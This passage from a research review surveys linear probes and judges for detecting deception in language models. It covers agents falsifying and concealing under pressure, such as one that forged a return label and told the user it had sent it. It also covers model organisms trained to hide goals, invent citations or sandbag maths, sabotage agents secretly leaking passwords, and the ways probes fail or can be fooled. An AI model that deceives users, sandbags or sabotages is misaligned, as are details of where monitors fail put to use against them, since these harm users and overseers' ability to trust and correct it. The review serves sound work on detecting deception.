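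These correlations are across responses from one model. Lying and concealment could still be correlated across a population of models, if models that conceal more also lie more.

There is some behavioural evidence that they do. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models tasks in simulated everyday applications, such as email and shopping, and put them under pressure. A language model then compared what each agent told the user with the record of what the agent had seen and done. It distinguished falsification (a false claim), concealment (leaving out an important fact the agent knew) and equivocation (evasive wording). In one task, an agent could not open a return label it was supposed to forward. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed that, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

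In the published counts, the nine models' rates of falsification and concealment have a correlation of 0.73. This is consistent with a general tendency to deceive, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.94. The models also differ clearly in how they deceive. GLM 5.3 FlashX falsified in 65 runs and concealed in only one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 falsified in 44 and concealed in 14. Testers should therefore measure the types of deception separately and combine them only if they correlate across models.

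### Changes of style and subject

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* trains probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The main dataset has 1,000 factual questions, each with an instruction to answer honestly and another to answer falsely. A second dataset contains role-play, and a third contains MASK examples in which a model contradicts its apparent belief. The table gives AUROC values.

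| Training data and test | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, tested on new facts | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Facts, tested on eight new styles (average) | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |
| Facts, tested on role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Facts, tested on MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play, tested on facts | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play, tested on MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |

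The words in the answers alone don't explain the first row, because a classifier based on word frequencies scored close to chance, with an AUROC between about 0.48 and 0.56. But telling the models to write like a pirate, a robot or a poet greatly weakened the probes, and at 27B the probes did no better than chance. The researcher suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which changes their activations more.

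Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on the other four to 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. The researcher concludes that the collapse at 27B came entirely from narrow training data. However, this experiment also used layer 34 of the 27B model instead of layer 27, and a probe trained at layer 34 without the extra styles already averaged 0.92 across the eight styles. Changing the layer therefore explains most of the recovery from 0.485, and adding styles explains the remaining rise to 0.99.

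Either way, a survey that uses a style-sensitive probe could mistake a family's usual way of writing for deception.

A change in the type of deception was harder to overcome. At 27B, the probe trained on facts usually gave honest MASK examples higher deception scores than deceptive ones (AUROC 0.147). Retraining the 12B and 27B probes at the layer that worked best for each new dataset made transfer slightly worse on average.

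The 4B and 27B probes evidently respond to the instruction to lie, whether or not the model obeys it. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie. The two probes identified these examples as well as they identified real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. On such prompts, a model that always refuses to lie could score the same as one that always complies.

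A survey of models' dispositions has to measure how they act when nobody tells them to deceive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B with spontaneous deception, in which the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so. The deception directions from the two situations had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, so they overlap only partly.

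A probe trained on instructed deception reached a balanced accuracy of 0.893 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.934 for a probe trained on spontaneous examples. The difference was much larger when the probe also had to classify the type of deception. The probe trained on instructed examples correctly labelled 99.5% of honest answers but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. A probe trained on spontaneous deception and tested on instructed deception labelled at least 92% of each category correctly. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect it can also detect instructed deception. These results come from one model, and a language model labelled the spontaneous examples.

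### Four explanations of how models represent deception

The Gemma 3 study sets out four hypotheses, with predictions fixed before the researcher collected any data.

If one direction represents all deception, a probe trained on any dataset should have an AUROC of at least 0.90 on the others. This prediction failed at every model size. A second test restricted the probe to the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. Its AUROC was 0.609 at 1B, 0.661 at 4B, 0.804 at 12B and 0.672 at 27B. The paper counts this as further evidence against a single direction, but the direction of greatest variation may have nothing to do with deception. An ordinary linear probe also uses just one direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data. One direction is therefore enough within a dataset, although none works across all three.

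The second hypothesis is that deception is represented in a subspace, a small set of directions, with different types of deception along different directions. Probes using the first five components scored 0.908, 0.981, 0.938 and 0.990 at the four sizes, and the researcher calls the hypothesis weakly supported. At every size, a separate test found no components of the difference between deceptive and honest activations that were larger than chance would produce.

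That test may have been unable to find any. It compared the variance of the real differences with the variance of copies in which the researcher had randomly reversed some of the signs. Suppose two differences along one direction are 4 and 6. Their mean is 5, and each is 1 away from it, so the variance is 1. With one sign reversed, 4 and −6 have a mean of −1 and a variance of 25. A consistent difference between honest and deceptive activations therefore has less variance than its sign-reversed copies, but the test was designed to detect more variance.

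The cone hypothesis is that moving one way along a direction indicates deception, but moving the opposite way does not indicate honesty. The researcher considers the result inconclusive at all four sizes because the planned tests needed the components that the previous test had not found.

**Entropy.** The probes may instead detect how uncertain a model is about its next token. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

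H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47 bits. Earlier work had found that lying models spread their probability over more tokens. The researcher calculated entropy at the layer each probe used, for all four sizes and all three datasets. Its correlation with the probe score never exceeded 0.454 in absolute value, and the sign varied. Removing the part of the signal that entropy could predict lowered AUROC by at most 0.004. This is strong evidence against the entropy hypothesis, at least for these datasets.

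### A high AUROC with a low detection rate

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to detect the three kinds of deception in their agents' runs. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on real runs by Gemini models. The threshold strongly affected how many of the 37 runs with false claims the probe caught.

| False-positive rate used to set the threshold | False-claim runs caught |
|---|---|
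| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

A combined detector for all three kinds of deception had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% of deceptive runs at the 2% threshold. The false-positive rates are per turn, not per run like the detection rates. Runs averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm may be higher than the false-positive rates in the table.

The number of runs counted as deceptive depends on the single threshold the tester chooses. If the percentages in the table applied to whole runs, and 10% of a model's runs contained false claims, the probe would flag 2.8% of runs at the strictest threshold, 7.5% at the middle one and 14.5% at the loosest. The prevalence correction recovers the 10% in each case, provided the tester knows the correct error rates.

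Now suppose the tester uses the middle threshold and its error rates for every model, including two models with a true rate of 10%. If the first model's scores are all slightly lower, the threshold might behave like the strictest one, and the corrected estimate would be (2.8 − 2)/(56.8 − 2) = 1.4%. If the second model's scores are slightly higher and the threshold behaves like the loosest one, the estimate would be 22.8%.

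The error rates are also uncertain for a single model. With 37 positive runs, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate of 56.8% is about 41% to 71%. If the probe flagged 7.5% of runs, the corrected estimate of the share of positive runs could be from about 8% to 14%, even if the false-positive rate were known exactly. The same recipe also works better in some models than in others. In tests by Cooney and colleagues, the standard probe's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.64 in Qwen3-4B to 0.95 in models such as Gemma 4 31B.

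The *AgentDecept* probes are also limited as measures of a model because Zhang and colleagues replayed the Gemini transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read GLM's activations. This method can score closed models, but the scores can reflect Gemini only through its transcripts.

### Do persona-derived axes solve the problem?

A probe can transfer poorly even when the activations contain the right information. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.706 on concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). When they trained the probe on about a dozen of the first 100 principal components, its AUROC rose to 0.929 and 0.832. The original probe had relied most on components that did not transfer well.

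The search for useful components had used labelled examples from the new datasets, which a tester may not have. In a version without these labels, a language model chose components by reading the examples that scored highest and lowest on each one. This version achieved 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) instead looked for useful directions by having a model play different characters. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and calculated the principal components of these averages. The first component cleanly separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones. They built similar axes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users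 what they want to hear.

They then described each response by its position along the first three components and trained probes on those three numbers. Across five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, this improved most transfers between datasets. The largest gains came where ordinary probes had transferred poorly. Some probes got worse on the dataset they were trained on, which is a reasonable trade-off for better transfer. Axes built from both sets of characters also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

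This partly addresses the problem of narrow training data. It is less convincing as evidence for one general trait, because the sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, and ordinary probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. An axis that covers both deception and sycophancy may also detect harmful behaviour in general. That could be useful for monitoring, but a survey of deception needs to distinguish a dishonest model from one that flatters its users. The evidence comes from two small Llama models, and some test sets have as few as 22 examples.

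The results also compare responses only within each model. The characters suggest a way to make scores more comparable between models, which is to place each model's default assistant on a scale from its honest characters to its deceptive ones. If a model's honest characters average 2, its deceptive ones average 10 and its default assistant scores 3, the assistant is one eighth of the way from honest to deceptive. Mahadik and Skapars found the default assistant near the honest characters, but did not test whether its position predicts how often a model deceives. If a model played deceptive characters more vividly, their scores would be higher, and its assistant would look more honest even if the assistant's own score stayed the same.

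### What an average score would have to show

Before treating an average probe score as a measure of a model's tendency to deceive, a tester would need to give every model the same scenarios, with no instruction to lie. The tester would also need to build each model's probe from the same instruction pairs, chosen in advance for a stated type of deception. Otherwise, a difference between two models' scores could come from the wording used to build their probes.

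The models also need the same opportunity to deceive, because a model can lie only about what it knows. Suppose a small model knows the answers to half of the questions and lies on 20% of those, while a large model knows all the answers and lies on 10%. Both lie on 10% of all the questions, but the small model lies twice as often when it knows the answer.

Giving agents the same tasks does not guarantee equal opportunity either. Zhang and colleagues ran 24 tasks in which a notice putting pressure on the agent was due at turn 15. Agents often finished before then, so the notice reached Gemini 3.8 Flash in nine tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only three. Applying the pressure at the start avoids this. Their benchmark also has a version of each task that can be used to measure how often a model misreports its work when it is not under pressure.

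Finally, a model's average probe score has to predict how often the model deceives, across models that were not used to build the probe. None of the studies above reports that correlation. Deception rates do vary across the nine models in *AgentDecept*, from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but six of the nine are closed, so outside testers cannot probe them.

The behavioural rates can be uncertain too. For GPT-6 Astra, the judge reached a verdict on 405 of 477 runs and found seven of them deceptive, a rate of 1.7%. Across all 477 runs, the rate would range from 1.5% if none of the undecided runs were deceptive to 16.6% if all of them were. A probe study would have to label the undecided runs before using the rate as its criterion, and deception is hard to label correctly when nobody told the model to lie.

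## Lie detectors tested on models trained to lie

To measure how often a probe catches deception, researchers need examples known to be deceptive and others known to be honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have them. A model that says something false may have made a mistake, be playing a role, or have come to believe what it says. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false, and strategic deception also requires that the model intends to mislead someone.

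One of their experiments illustrates the problem of changed beliefs. They gave Google's Gemini a system prompt that said it was Qwen, a model from another company, and Gemini then claimed to be Qwen. A common labeling method compares such answers with the model's answers under a neutral prompt. Because the two answers contradict each other, this method would call the claim a lie even if the system prompt had changed what Gemini believed.

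Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini was lying when it claimed to be Qwen. When Gemini had been playing a character from the MASK benchmark, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again once told to stop role-playing and describe itself. With the Qwen prompt, it was very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. An instruction to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect, which suggests that Gemini was not just obeying its system prompt. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about what it was. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a determined liar might be equally persistent. But if they are right, a probe that scores the claim as honest is correct, and a benchmark with the usual labels would count that score as an error.

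### Planting a secret

Researchers have tried to get more reliable labels by building model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait. If a developer trains a model to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, the denial seems certain to be a lie. Smith and colleagues were at first optimistic about this approach but came to think it does not solve the main problem. Fine-tuning changes what a model says, but it may or may not change what the model believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned to give them automatically, or it may have come to believe that those answers are right when Alice asks.

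Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of existing open-weight model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 of their own by combining seven hidden behaviours with two base models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, leaving out one combination because the model would not lie consistently. One organism invents citations when answering questions about AI safety. Another assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender, and a third deliberately does badly on maths questions in English.

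To build each organism, Cooney and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour and had the base model answer about 2,000 questions under it, along with ordinary trivia. A second model made small corrections to the answers. The transcripts included the base model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and the researchers discarded any in which this reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief. They then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the base model on the remaining transcripts.

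A model could learn to write such reasoning without holding the belief, so they also tested two kinds of organism on new tasks that made the belief relevant without asking about it. For instance, when a user asked for a French translation of "I was very pleased with the trip", the organism trained to assume a female user chose the feminine "contente" rather than the masculine "content". On such tasks, the gender organisms acted on the trained belief 60% of the time when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. An earlier organism by other researchers, trained to assume a female user, still assumed a man 23% of the time. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

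This is better evidence of belief than researchers had for most earlier model organisms, but it is partly circular. A model passes the check only if researchers can detect that it believes something it denies, and here they could see the belief in its chain of thought. A model that hid its beliefs there too would fail the check, and might also be harder for a probe to catch.

### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

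Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- The standard deception probe, trained on honest and dishonest instructions.
- A "Did-You-Lie" probe, which asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activation at its yes-or-no answer. Its training examples include lies that the model confesses and lies that it maintains.
- A classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a statement and uses the probabilities of the answers.
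- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the chain of thought.

The test of prompted lies used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, combined with 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. The test of trained lies used direct questions about each organism's hidden behaviour, and about other behaviours it could honestly deny. The table shows the medians for the detectors that do not read the reasoning.

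| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted, trained | AUROC: prompted, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.85, 0.52 | 0.91, 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81, 0.65 | 0.87, 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85, 0.50 | 0.93, 0.62 |

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

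The standard probe still tended to score trained lies higher than honest answers, but its threshold barely separated the two. Cooney and colleagues had set that threshold on ordinary requests, and it evidently did not work for answers to questions about secret behaviour. A survey that counts lies would have to measure false alarms on the same kind of question it uses to look for lies.

The probes also seem to fail for different reasons. When the researchers only prompted Qwen 3.5 27B to hide what it knew about the user's gender, the standard probe performed at chance, so it does not detect this kind of lie well even when the model hasn't been trained to lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning the model made this probe less effective.

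### Detection improves in more capable models

The comparison of prompted lies covered 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. Each detector did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Cooney and colleagues measured capability by score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, rather than by size. A much smaller model can score higher on this index. For example, Qwen3.5-4B scores 27, while Llama 3.3 70B scores 14.

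Part of the judge's improvement probably comes from having more text to read. Its four lowest scores, from 0.52 to 0.60, were on Llama 3.3 and older Gemma models, which do not write a chain of thought before answering. The trend also covers only prompted lies, and the organisms come from two closely related models, so nobody knows whether trained lies become easier to detect as models improve.

Better detection in more capable models helps with monitoring but can distort comparisons between models. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the standard probe's balanced accuracies of 0.64 on Qwen3-4B and 0.95 on Qwen3.5-27B would mean that it catches 29% of the smaller model's lies and 91% of the larger one's. If both models lied in 10% of their answers, the probe would flag 3.8% of the smaller model's answers and 10% of the larger one's, so the larger model would appear to lie more than twice as often.

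### Liars' Bench and transfer to new lies

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark from Kretschmar and colleagues, combines prompted and trained lies from four open-weight models: Mistral Small 3.1 24B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. In some settings a system prompt tells the model to lie, and in others the user says the answer will be used to cause harm, which gives the model a reason to lie. The trained lies include hiding knowledge of the user's gender and answering reading questions badly when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase. Cooney and colleagues report that both the standard probe and the unrelated-questions classifier had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the benchmark's settings.

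Some of these failures may be due to wrong labels. In one setting, a user asks a multiple-choice question about dangerous biology, chemistry or computer security, and the benchmark counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answered harmless versions of the question correctly. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for the Llama 3.3 examples. It disagreed with the key in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. They are unsure how much this affects the results. If a third of the labelled lies were actually honest, a perfect detector would appear to miss a third of the labelled lies.

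A wrong answer may also not be a real lie. In an earlier version of this setting, Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then told the user it had done so on purpose. That looks more like an awkward refusal than an attempt to deceive.

Another explanation is that probes transfer poorly between types of lie. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used Liars' Bench to test what an outside auditor gains from access to a model's internals. They trained a separate probe for each of the four models, using true-or-false questions that the model had been instructed to answer either truthfully or deceptively. They started with only the question and reply as input, then added a summary of the reply's token probabilities, and then added hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

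Detectors using only the text reached an AUROC of 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, so much of the signal was available without access to the model's internals. On average, adding the layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that layer, 100 transcripts gave an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without it. With the layer and 3,000 transcripts, the AUROC was 0.98.

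These gains did not carry over well to other types of lie. With all the data and layers, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the type of lie used in training and only 0.67 on new types. On the multiple-choice questions with a harmful purpose, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. Once the probe had access to hidden layers, more training data usually made transfer slightly worse, lowering AUROC by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes learned details of the training lies, including traces of the instruction to deceive. If so, more examples of the same type of lie would make a probe more specialised without making it better at detecting other lies.

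### Broader training in FIBS

*Telling FIBS* reports much better results with broader training data. FIBS is a set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including role-play, deception games and conversations in which an assistant misreports what a tool returned. In these transcripts, the context shows that a statement is false, such as when a tool returns an error and the assistant says the task succeeded, so the label doesn't depend on guessing what a particular model believes.

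Most of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". At test time, the researchers often insert "Yes" and "No" as alternative answers, score both, and subtract one score from the other. If the answers score 5 and 1 in one conversation and 8 and 4 in another, the difference is 4 in both, because subtraction cancels anything that raises both scores equally. It could also cancel a fixed offset between two models, but not a difference in slope.

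The sabotage tests used agents with access to tools. Each agent had an ordinary task, and in some runs its instructions also included a secret one, such as leaking passwords. In SHADE-Arena, one of two such test environments, the best probe separated steps that served the secret task from other steps with an AUROC of 0.987. The best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions reached 0.977. The other steps included earlier ones from the same sabotage runs, so the probe was detecting more than the presence of secret instructions. But the agents were instructed to carry out sabotage, so the result doesn't measure how often an agent would do it unprompted.

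The researchers also tested the probes on seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms, all built on Qwen 3.6 27B, and on one of their own, which secretly recommends a fictional company called Bird Labs. They removed the chain of thought so that the probes could not detect a confession written there. Each organism lied when it denied its own hidden goal and was honest when it denied goals it did not have. The same denial could be a lie from one organism and true from another, so no monitor could distinguish the two using only the text.

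The table compares their most flexible probe with a self-report score, which uses the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No" when asked if it responded truthfully. The last column is the share of lies the probe caught when at most 2% of honest answers exceeded the threshold.

| Organism | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies the probe caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
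| Flattery of Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invented citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Poor maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |
| Assumes user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Assumes user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |

### Why the two studies disagree

The median probe AUROC in this table is 0.91, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe in Cooney and colleagues' tests. The gap is much smaller when a threshold is applied to both. The median share of lies caught is 40%, with 2% false alarms, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.65 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The FIBS researchers also set each threshold using the organism's own honest answers in the test, while Cooney and colleagues had to use thresholds set on ordinary requests.

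More training data may explain some of the improvement in AUROC. In the sabotage tests, the probes kept improving up to about 153,000 transcripts. The number of sources mattered less than expected, and changing it moved the average AUROC by no more than 0.015 when there were at least 15,000 transcripts. Probe design mattered little for the organisms, since simple linear probes averaged over several layers had a median AUROC of 0.90.

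The self-report scores suggest that the test setting matters more than the training data. Self-report used no probe or training transcripts, and its median was also 0.91. Asking whether the answer was truthful, with the reasoning removed, was therefore enough to get most of the result. Cooney and colleagues let their reasoning models think before answering the follow-up question, which could have allowed an organism to prepare its denial. The FIBS researchers also kept only the lies that a monitor could recognise from the chain of thought and the honest denials that it did not flag. This made the labels cleaner but may have removed the harder cases.

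The maths organism is a problem for both studies. Because the probe did badly on it, the FIBS researchers looked for evidence that the organism, when asked, did not believe it had a hidden goal. When they put an example of its poor maths in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Yet on 94% of new maths questions, this kind of organism reasoned about underperforming. Both results could be right if the model has the belief while doing maths but not while answering questions about itself. However, a tester who attributes every missed lie to a missing belief could never discover that a probe has failed.

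The Bird Labs organism was designed to test this kind of dependence on context. It has a secret goal only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, and it behaves normally for free users. The two prompts differed by only one line, but at the same threshold the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers and 2% of its denials to free users. The probe tracked the change correctly, but a survey that used only the free-user prompt would miss the goal.

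### A perfect score from two fine-tuned copies

In Zolfaghari (2026), *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, probes scored almost perfectly on five models of 1.4 to 9 billion parameters from four families. The AUROC reached 1.000 within the first three layers in four of the models, and was 0.9997 at layer 23 in the fifth, Pythia-1.4B.

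These scores may not reflect a dishonesty signal that all the models share. Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy of each model on correct answers and another on plausible wrong answers, and trained a probe to tell the two copies' activations apart. The text probably differed between the two classes too, because the probe had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.84 even before fine-tuning, when the copies were identical. That would be impossible if both classes had contained the same text.

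A probe can succeed at this task by identifying which copy it is applied to. To test this, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random sets of examples unrelated to honesty. A probe distinguished these copies with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. The direction that separated them was almost at right angles to the one that separated the honest and dishonest copies, so the two signals differ. But removing the direction that separated the randomly trained copies still reduced the honesty probe's confidence. The honesty direction also performed barely better than chance on reworded questions, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.59.

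Even if the probe were sound, these scores could not rank the five models. Four are identical and the fifth differs by 0.0003, which leaves too little variation to correlate with behaviour. AUROC also does not measure how strong the trait is, so a copy that answers every question wrongly and one that answers half of them wrongly could both score 1.0. Zolfaghari does not claim that the dishonest copies know the right answers, so their errors may not be lies.

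### What planted traits can calibrate

Model organisms are most useful for estimating a probe's error rates. The tester knows which answers are meant to be lies, so the share of them that the probe flags estimates its sensitivity. The share of the same model's honest answers that the probe flags estimates its false-positive rate. Both sets of answers come from one network, so differences in fine-tuning don't confound the comparison.

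Tests on unaltered models can also reveal false alarms, and the rate can vary greatly between model families. Cooney and colleagues asked models about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained them to have. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for the two Qwen models. A detector based on confessions would therefore need separate calibration for Llama and Qwen.

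Models trained to lie could also show whether a probe measures degrees of dishonesty. Researchers would need copies of one model that lie at, say, 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% of opportunities, like the copies that Buchanan and Foster trained to have different levels of risk aversion. Repeating this in several model families would directly test measurement invariance, which here means that the same rate of lying gives the same average score in each family. The models in these studies are mostly all-or-nothing, so they cannot provide this check.

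The error rates apply to other models only if their lies resemble the planted ones. Suppose a probe flags 4% of an unaltered model's answers and has a false-positive rate of 2%. If it catches 94% of lies, as it did for Bird Labs, the corrected estimate is that 2.2% of the answers are lies. If it catches 40%, the median for the eight organisms, the estimate is 5.3%. If it catches 5%, as with the maths organism, the estimate is 67%. The score doesn't show which of these organisms an unaltered model is most like. Cooney and colleagues also warn that their organisms probably still resemble models following a system prompt, and that lying could look different inside the network if it emerged in ordinary training.

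Studying more model organisms can't show how common lying is among unaltered models. All 13 of Cooney and colleagues' organisms have a hidden behaviour because the researchers put it there. If another team trained 50 honest copies and 50 dishonest ones, the 50% rate would also be the researchers' choice. Estimating the real rate still requires behavioural tests on a random sample of the surveyed models.

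## Putting scores from different models on one scale

A risk probe might give one model an average score of 2.1 and another 1.4 even if the first model is no more risk-seeking, because each score depends on the coordinates of that model's activations. Activations can differ in dimension. Phi-3-mini's have 3,072 numbers and Llama 3.1 8B's have 4,096, so a probe for one can't be applied to the other. The basis can also differ, so that the same concept lies along different directions in different models. So can the scale. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that activations at one middle layer have a typical length of about 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma 3 12B.

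### A rotated copy of the same model

In a hypothetical model A, each activation has two numbers, and the first represents risk. A risk probe with weights (1, 0) gives a prompt with activation (2.1, −1.4) a score of 2.1. Model B is a copy of A with every activation rotated by 90 degrees and the later layers adjusted to compensate, so both models give identical answers.

The rotation turns (x, y) into (−y, x), so the same prompt has activation (1.4, 2.1) in B, and A's probe scores it 1.4. The rotation can also change the order of prompts. A second prompt with activation (1, −3) in A scores 1, below the first prompt. In B its activation is (3, 1), so A's probe scores it 3, above the first prompt.

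In B, risk lies along (0, 1), and a probe with those weights again gives the first prompt a score of 2.1. But if B's activations were also twice as long, the score from this probe would be 4.2.

Real models with matching dimensions have the same problem. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. On trivia questions, the moved probes had an average AUROC of 0.48, no better than chance.

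Researchers have four main ways to make scores more comparable:

| Method | Main assumption | What each new model requires |
|---|---|---|
| Separate probes, standardised on shared inputs | Every model has the same level of the trait on the shared inputs | Labelled examples and the shared inputs |
| One probe for all versions of a base model | Fine-tuning has not moved the direction, zero point or spacing for unrelated reasons | Only the survey prompts |
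| A linear map between activation spaces | The map is accurate for the trait as well as for the texts used to fit it | Activations on many texts, often thousands |
| Relative representations | Inputs have the same relation to the anchor inputs in every model | Activations on a few hundred anchors |

### Separate probes with standardised scores

The simplest method is to train a probe on each model's own activations and standardise its scores:

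z = (s − m) / d

Here s is the raw score, and m and d are the mean and standard deviation of that model's scores on shared reference inputs. If m and d are 1.5 and 1.0 in the first model and 0.8 and 0.5 in the second, the scores of 2.1 and 1.4 become 0.6 and 1.2, so the second model now looks more risk-seeking.

The result depends heavily on the reference inputs. If they are the survey prompts, every model's average becomes zero and all differences between models disappear. Neutral reference inputs avoid this, but if one model is bolder than others on every input, including the neutral ones, part of that real difference would still be lost.

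Standardising also can't make probes agree if they measure different things. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, Cadile (2025) built probes for empathy, defined as a willingness to set a task aside to help someone. The probes were for Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B, a version of Llama without safety training. Two other models wrote the training texts, with instructions to prioritise either human wellbeing or efficiency at the task. On 15 held-out pairs of texts, the probes at the best layers had AUROC values from 0.996 to 1.00.

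The raw gap between the average scores of empathic and non-empathic texts was 0.70 in Dolphin, 5.20 in Phi-3 and 12.34 in Qwen. Dividing each gap by the typical spread within a class gives about 2.5, 3.9 and 3.6, so most of the difference between the models' raw gaps came from scale.

Cadile then applied each model's probe to the same 12 texts written by Phi-3, which people had rated for empathy. The scores from Phi-3's probe correlated with the human ratings at 0.71. Cadile reports cross-model agreement of only −0.06 for Qwen and 0.18 for Dolphin, but does not make clear whether these figures compare the probes with Phi-3's scores or with the human ratings. With 12 texts, the 95% confidence intervals are about −0.61 to 0.53 for Qwen and −0.44 to 0.68 for Dolphin, so moderate agreement remains possible.

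Cadile attributes the low agreement to the models' different coordinates, but that can't be the reason, because the probes for Qwen and Dolphin were built in each model's own coordinates. The probes may instead have learned different features of the training texts that each separated the two classes well.

### One probe for versions of the same base model

Fine-tuned versions of one base model start with the same coordinates, so a tester can apply one version's probe directly to the others, though the evidence that this works is mixed. Gilg and colleagues' preference probe worked on 11 copies of Llama with trained characters, but their probe for Qwen's default assistant failed on the sadistic version.

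Smaller updates can also weaken a probe. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on two sizes of Qwen 2.5 to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar. They then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples, half of which taught the models to refuse. Ordinary probes lost more accuracy than probes that used relative representations.

A survey also needs the zero point to stay the same across models, which AUROC doesn't test. Zolfaghari could almost perfectly distinguish copies of a model fine-tuned on different random examples, so even irrelevant training shifts the activations. If it shifts them along the risk direction, a copy's average risk score will change even if the copy gambles no more than before. A tester could measure this effect by fine-tuning several copies on irrelevant texts and comparing their average scores. Differences of that size between the surveyed models would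 not be good evidence of different attitudes to risk.

### A linear map between activation spaces

For models with different coordinates, a researcher can run both on the same texts and fit a map that predicts A's activations from B's:

h_A(x) ≈ M h_B(x) + b

Here x is a text, M is a table of weights and b is a constant vector. Ridge regression chooses M and b to minimise

Σ ‖h_A(x) − M h_B(x) − b‖² + α‖M‖²

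where the sum covers all the texts and α sets the penalty on large weights. A's probe, with weights w_A, then gives B a score of w_A · (M h_B(x) + b). In the toy example with doubled activations, B's activation for the first prompt is (2.8, 4.2). The correct map rotates it back and halves it to (2.1, −1.4), so the score is 2.1, as in A.

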